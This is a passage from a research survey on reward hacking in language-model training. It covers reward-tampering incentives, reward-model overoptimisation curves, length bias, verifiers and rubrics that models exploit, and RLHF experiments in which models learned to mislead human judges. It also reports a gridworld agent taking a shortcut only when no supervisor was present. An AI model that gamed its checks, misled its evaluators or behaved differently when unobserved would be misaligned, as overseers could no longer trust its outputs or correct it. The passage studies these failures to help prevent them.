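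Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. To find such goals, they draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. If an agent can write to the computer that stores its reward function, a path runs from its actions through the stored function to its later rewards. Because an arrow marks only a possible influence, the lack of a path rules out an incentive, but finding a path doesn't prove that one exists.

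The proposed designs remove the incentive by cutting these paths. In current-RF optimisation ("RF" stands for reward function), the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and judges them by its current reward function, so a plan does not score higher because it replaces that function. The agent may, however, have a reason to block legitimate updates, since an updated agent would pursue something else, and Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too. Whether it has that reason depends on whether it takes the behaviour of its later, updated self into account when it plans. For input tampering, they point to Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base utility on the agent's model of the world. An agent that knows it has covered its own camera would then gain nothing from the pleasant picture. Everitt and colleagues argue that a combination of designs can remove both incentives, however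 capable the agent becomes.

These designs are meant for agents that choose actions by predicting their consequences. GRPO reinforces whatever earned a high reward, so a model that happens to pass by editing a test file will do so more often, whether or not it planned to. The analysis is still useful for such training. If the grader runs its own copy of the tests on a machine the model cannot reach, the model cannot change the reward function. It could still tamper with the function's inputs, because the grader has to run the model's code.

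### How often real training meets these conditions

The theorems do not show how often any of this happens. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the whole score for two reward models, since nobody could observe the error separately. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave for future work the question of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Moya and colleagues chose the starting shares of hacks in their simulations and assumed exact gradients and a fixed verifier. A commercial training run might begin with hacks in 30 percent of accepted answers or in 0.1 percent, and the developer cannot tell which from the training record. To find out, researchers need a second, better measure of quality that they can follow during training. The earliest systematic attempts to do this used learned reward models.

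## Experiments on learned reward models

Human judges are too expensive to score a policy's answers throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this model's score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

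They optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers differ from its usual ones by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The second was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

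### A curve that rises and falls

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model has a gold reward of zero by definition. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the first steps of optimisation increase the gold reward, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that gain diminishes with further optimisation.

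With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the first formula, the gold reward is 0.9 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$. By $d = 10$ it is back at zero, so the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ where it occurs. These coefficients are only for illustration, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

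Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their results. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in RLHF training runs, in which scores on downstream evaluations peak and then decline while the reward keeps climbing.

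Theory rules out light-tailed errors that are independent of answer quality as an explanation for the decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately. It fits the suggestion by Kwa and colleagues that reward models' errors depend on answer quality.

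### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were more robust. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

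More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise it at all. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a scaling law based on a similar experiment with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log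 M}$ by only about a quarter.

The exact form of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted clearly better.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. No policy in this model can gain more than

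$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have not tested this advice on human preferences or by training a policy. They selected from, or reweighted, answers that a fixed model had already written.

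Gao and colleagues found that runs with different KL penalties reached the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that RLHF with a KL penalty ended far better than RLHF without one. The two findings are compatible, because stopping the unpenalised run sooner might also have avoided much of the loss.

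KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for the other.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

People can be right to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain a step they needed. The reward model then learns that length correlates with quality, which is true in its training data. Gao and colleagues describe two ways that relying on this correlation can go wrong. Length may stop helping beyond the range of the training data, while the reward model continues to reward it. Or length and quality may both result from something else, such as how informative an answer is, so that padding increases the length without adding information.

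Length is a borderline case. Padding that did no harm would fit the definition of a benign shift, but it would also fit the definition of an exploitative one, because the gain in reward would vanish under a measure that ignored length. In practice, padding takes time to read and computing power to produce, so a developer who cares about either should count it as exploitation. Extra length is harmless when it contains something the user wanted, which developers can test by comparing answers while holding either content or length fixed.

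Such comparisons suggest that much of the apparent gain from early RLHF came from longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes how Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward that depended only on answer length. This produced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. An evaluation that shows such an improvement must favour long answers. When other researchers corrected the chat benchmark AlpacaEval for length, its agreement with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

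Length inflation persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training against a reward model doubled the average length of answers from the open model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO that rescales rewards to discourage padding performed about as well as standard GRPO or better in the paper's tests. It raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training.

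Some current reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would prefer each version of the correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older model did little better than chance with the short version but usually preferred the long version to the wrong answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, scored the wrong answer above the long version more often than above the short one. Policies trained against such a model might learn to leave out steps that readers need, and a developer who only watched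 for growing answers would miss this.

### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy for padding is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a 3-billion-parameter model against a leading open reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens and repeated each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

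Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction like this often redirects optimisation to another trait that the reward model overvalues. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the set, because the trained policy may produce answers that the set does not represent. Developers therefore have to examine the answers that the policy gives after training, and track traits besides the one they corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to establish success.

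Fein and colleagues tried to remove length bias by editing the reward model's internal activations. They took the average difference between its activations for wordy and concise correct answers as a "length" direction, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced length bias in both old and new reward models without noticeably lowering their general accuracy. A similar edit reduced the models' bias against expressions of doubt, which had lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percent on average when added to the correct answer. The technique did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or for preferences for a particular language model's style. These experiments tested the reward models' scores, so they do not rule out the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues observed during training.

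Another approach is to train several reward models as an ensemble and combine their scores. With a conservative rule, such as using the lowest score, an answer is less likely to score well because of one model's mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which conservative rules substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly with noisy labels. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some failures remained because all the members made the same mistakes.

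Averaging has this limit because it reduces the models' independent errors but not a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of $n$ unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But if all the models learned from labellers who liked long answers, their average will favour long answers too. Suppose that each model's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 comes from a shared bias and 0.75 is independent. The standard deviation of the average error is then 1 for a single model, 0.63 for five and 0.51 for a hundred, and it stays above 0.5 however many models are added.

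Limited compute makes it harder to keep the members of a reward model ensemble from making the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, in which the members share most of one network or researchers average the parameters of several models into one. Members that share a network probably also share more errors, which would weaken the ensemble's protection.

### When the flawed grader is a person

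Experiments with a gold model always have a better judge that can reveal the decline. Outside the laboratory, people often both supply the training data and judge the result, so a weakness in human judgement can affect both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model specific to this task. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,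 and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but the judges approved more of the answers and made more mistakes:

| Setting | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
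|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a judge wrote, although training had not used those tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the judges approved far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary training.

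*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people, but a later check of its code casts doubt on whether the training setup was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models graded answers about a passage without seeing it, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 86 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

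Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original setup. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the original decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

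Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The judges' mistakes still show that a model can become more convincing to people without becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens when the grader has the information it needs. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since people often judge answers without checking long sources. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this problem has appeared in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

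### What a simulated judge leaves out

Researchers can measure the decline with a gold reward model because they treat its score as the truth. Gao and colleagues took their gold model from the InstructGPT project, whose reward models often mispredicted the labellers' choices. They note that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, including cases where an answer only appears to match what the labeller wanted.

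Simulations can make overoptimisation look milder than it is when the gold model and the proxy share biases. If both overvalue long answers, for example, padding counts as a real improvement. Shared biases are likely because the two models often have similar architectures and training data, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the proxy also learned directly from the gold model's labels. Simulations can also make overoptimisation look worse than it is, since a proxy with 3 million parameters is much cruder than anything a developer would use today.

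The curves are therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for where a particular run will peak. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating to more capable systems, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Lamparth and colleagues avoided part of the problem by checking their trained model's answers to factual questions against an answer key, and found a loss of accuracy that the reward did not reflect.

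## Experiments on verifiers and rubrics

An automatic check follows fixed rules that can test for the wrong thing, even though it looks harder to game than a learned reward model, which has to predict what people like. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches verifiers for faults before training starts, points to programming verifiers that run only the visible tests or treat printed output as evidence of correctness.

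An answer key in mathematics leaves less room for error, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) says that the proxy and the true objective nearly coincide there. How a verifier compares an answer with the key still matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to recheck a policy's answers during mathematics training, and found that the policy exploited a verifier model fine-tuned for the comparison. A rule-based verifier and a verifier model without that fine-tuning did not show the same instability.

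### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inductive reasoning, or working out a general rule from examples. Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a minimal logical rule that explains the labels, for instance that trains with a red car go east. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty.

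Because the same rule can take many forms, the usual verifier applies a model's rule to the trains in the task and checks that every label is correct, rather than comparing the rule with a reference answer. A model can pass this check by stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on, without giving a rule that would apply to a new train. Some models wrote such lists openly. GPT-5 once disguised one as a rule by saying that a train was eastbound if it had one of several cars, which it identified by name.

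Helff and colleagues expose these shortcuts by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a real rule still works, but a list of named trains fails because those names no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

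| Model | Solved, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The usual verifier would have passed GPT-5 nano on about 77 percent of the hardest tasks, although nano found a real rule in only 3 percent of them. It would have passed GPT-5 on about 50 percent. More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to find more rules and more shortcuts. Across all models, more than 90 percent of shortcuts came from the harder half of the benchmark.

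Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because eight models that they classify as trained without it produced none. This comparison is weak evidence because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. The two 32B OLMo models make a better comparison. The newer one had the same training setup but a longer RLVR stage, and shortcuts rose from 0 to 13.

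The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with the renamed check. Under the usual verifier, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the usual check then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the lax check caused the shortcuts. But renaming would not catch every shortcut. A list that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would pass both checks.

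### Wrong programs that pass a real test suite

The train benchmark has an obvious loophole, and a commonly used test suite may behave differently. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some with the original tests and others with the additional ones. Each of the two reward setups had five runs of 400 steps.

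The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but this had almost no effect on what the models learned. On new problems, the models trained with the additional tests passed only 0.20 points more often, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Two other small models gave similar results. Wrong programs earned about the same share of the reward at the start of training as at the end, and the share did not grow when training was extended to twice the length. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

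The result probably differs from the train experiment because a list of labels works on every train task, so each success reinforces the same habit. A bug that happens to pass three tests on one problem doesn't help on the next. In the largest group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different, and none looked like an attempt to cheat.

The damage from a faulty verifier therefore depends on the pattern of its errors as well as how often it makes them. Random errors tend to average out over training, but a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that different patterns of systematic error could delay learning, stop it early or make performance collapse, even on a simple task. The overall error rate did not predict which would happen.

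### One exact verifier and seven faulty ones

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor using a task where they could compute every answer's true reward. The task uses gates, which are sets of rules that allow or block a software agent's request based on ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the user has logged in. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to go through them all. The model is given the request, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

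An outcome reward checks only whether the explanation names the right decision. To build a process reward, which also scores the reasons, Arunkumar and colleagues call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Their program lists every minimal set for every request. The precision $P$ of an explanation is the share of its cited features that belong to some minimal set, and its recall $R$ is the share of the best-matching minimal set that it cites. The reward is

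$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length or naming the wrong decision. One explanation from late in a run cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives a reward of 0.55.

The researchers then built seven faulty verifiers, each with one common weakness, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every answer, but only the faulty one affected training. Before training, they measured each verifier's ranking error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

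| Verifier used in training | What it checks or gets wrong | Ranking error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing wrong | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
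| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature at random | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The runs fell into four patterns. Under the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which these verifiers did not penalize. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on new gates reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations cited more features without getting longer, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

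The model learned almost nothing from the outcome-only verifier. In 137 of the 150 steps, every answer named the right decision, so all the answers in a group received the same reward and their advantages were zero. The true score drifted slightly downward. Random noise weakened the training signal without favouring any particular trick, and the true score fell as the noise increased. The other three verifiers gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and did little or no harm.

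Ranking error alone does not explain these differences, because the outcome-only verifier had the highest error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues also consider how many steps give the model any signal, and whether the verifier scores answers too high or too low on average. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. An overly generous verifier can reward a bad habit that the model can adopt, while an overly strict one mostly withholds reward from good answers. They fitted this relation after the first set of runs, so those runs do not test it.

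A second implementation, with different software settings and another small model, confirmed part of the result. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and in seven the drop exceeded two standard errors. But the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. Doubling the length of training on the second model caused no measurable drop. Giving that model more supervised training beforehand increased the drop from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that it needed some competence at the task before it could exploit the verifier.

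Arunkumar and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with real access policies but got a null result. They converted 14 public policies into gates and trained on nine of them. A good explanation usually needed only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759. Even the exact verifier gave no training signal in 85 of 150 steps. The sufficiency verifier again caused the largest loss, 0.033, but with a standard error of 0.043 this was indistinguishable from zero.

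They also used the five remaining policies to test models trained on the artificial gates. The model that had learned padding kept padding and had the highest combined score of all the models, 0.779, because citing nearly everything raised its recall to 0.965. Its precision was tied for the lowest. A combined score can therefore hide exploitation even when the measurement behind it is exact.

### Rubrics that graders misapply

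Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single right answer to check against. A developer can instead write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "names at least three symptoms". A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studies two ways this can fail. The verifier may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

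The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, using a weak and a strong verifier for each subject. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects but cost much more to run.

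Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation rate every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. For example, if the verifier newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected four of them, the rate would be 40 percent.

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while with the strong verifier it ended at 0.316.

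The exploitation rate can rise even if the model isn't learning to exploit the verifier, because once a model stops improving, fewer of its newly credited criteria reflect real gains and the verifier's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share. The continued rise in training reward is better evidence that the model was learning to benefit from those mistakes. The lower rate under the strong verifier is also hard to interpret. On answers graded by human experts, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

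The researchers used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29 percent it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. These proportions barely changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited existing weaknesses more often without finding new kinds of weakness.

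Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was hidden. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors, but this measure also uses the model's understanding of the rubric's text, so the two results are consistent.

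### Rubrics that leave out what matters

To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong verifier. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without them, the judges preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, their ratings changed as follows:

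| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90 percent of their weight to things an answer should contain and 9 percent to things it should avoid, such as errors. During training, answers met a larger share of the "contain" criteria (42.5 percent, up from 27.6) and a slightly smaller share of the "avoid" criteria. They also nearly tripled in length and made more false claims. A better verifier would not have prevented this, because most of the added material earned credit under the rubric as written.

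The size of the decline depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which penalized the kind of change that training produced. The judges' lower ratings for factual correctness are more worrying than those for length. But when answers met more of the "contain" criteria, the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims, while the proportion of false claims did not rise. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rebalanced rubrics, so they present the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers as a correlation. They also ran each setting only once.

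### Scale, exploration and credit assignment

In the rubric study, the exploitation rate under the weak verifier rose by about 25 points in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the two larger models earned higher scores from the panel. Larger models and better training algorithms might still avoid some of the failures described above.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested several possible remedies in gridworlds, small maps that a language model reads as text and moves through one square at a time. Training used an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns points for entering arrow squares. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want it to take the shortcut.

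Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned to collect points in Boat Race by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, whereas completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, while two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 and 10. The gap between observed and hidden reward was about 15 points at both sizes. The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two games stopped before training had converged.

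Other changes to training did not help. Çağatan and Zhao tried an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts, but it led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and a longer record of past moves made no difference. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

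The reward values may be a simpler explanation than the failure of exploration that Çağatan and Zhao propose. They argue that the models found an easy source of points before they ever tried the intended behaviour. But a much larger model that completed laps without any training in the game earned an observed reward of about 24, barely more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward than the intended behaviour when the supervisor is absent. Better exploration cannot correct a reward that is at least as high for the exploit as for the intended behaviour.

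A third game, Island Navigation, is a clearer case of failed exploration because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the game quickly and lost fewer points than wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal instead. Larger models and more exploration may well help when the reward is right but the model hasn't found the best behaviour.

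The gridworld results are also better than the gap between the two rewards suggests. The 7-billion-parameter model's hidden reward was −23 in Boat Race and −56 in Absent Supervisor before training, and training raised both, so it improved the behaviour the designers cared about. This was not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to fall below its starting value. The prompts also did not tell the models the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a larger, untrained model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22.

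### What a known true reward allows

All five training studies compare the reward with a second measure, but they differ in how far one can trust that measure.

| Study | Reward used in training | Better measure | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Rule checked on the original trains | Rule checked after renaming | 7 billion |
| Zhang | About 3 tests per problem | About 105 other tests | 1.5 billion |
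| Arunkumar and colleagues | Seven faulty verifiers | Exact calculation over every case | 4 billion |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language model with a rubric | Panel of three models, with and without the rubric | 32 billion |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Observed points | Hidden points | 14 billion |

An exact measure lets researchers classify each answer and attribute a difference between two runs to the verifier. *Countdown-Code* uses arithmetic puzzles for this reason. The model edits a solution file and can also edit the file that tests it, and a separate calculation checks whether the solution is right. An answer that passes the test file but fails the calculation is a hack by definition. Zhang's measure was less certain because a program that failed the additional tests was not always wrong. An audit confirmed real bugs in only about 48 percent of the rewarded programs that failed them.

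The experiments that calculate the true reward exactly have the clearest results but use the least typical tasks, because developers who could calculate it would normally train on it. Developers rely on proxies for work like medical advice, where nobody has an exact measure. The rubric study is closest to practical use, but its conclusions depend on the judgement of three language models.

Experiments on small models could understate or overstate the problem in a large training run. Small models may be unable to find complicated exploits, as the need for some initial competence in the gate experiments suggests. But they are also worse at the real task, which makes an easy shortcut more attractive. This may be why GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took only four. Each experiment also repeats one kind of task for the whole run, so a single trick can keep earning reward. A commercial run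 mixes many kinds of task, and a trick would have to work on many of them to spread as quickly.

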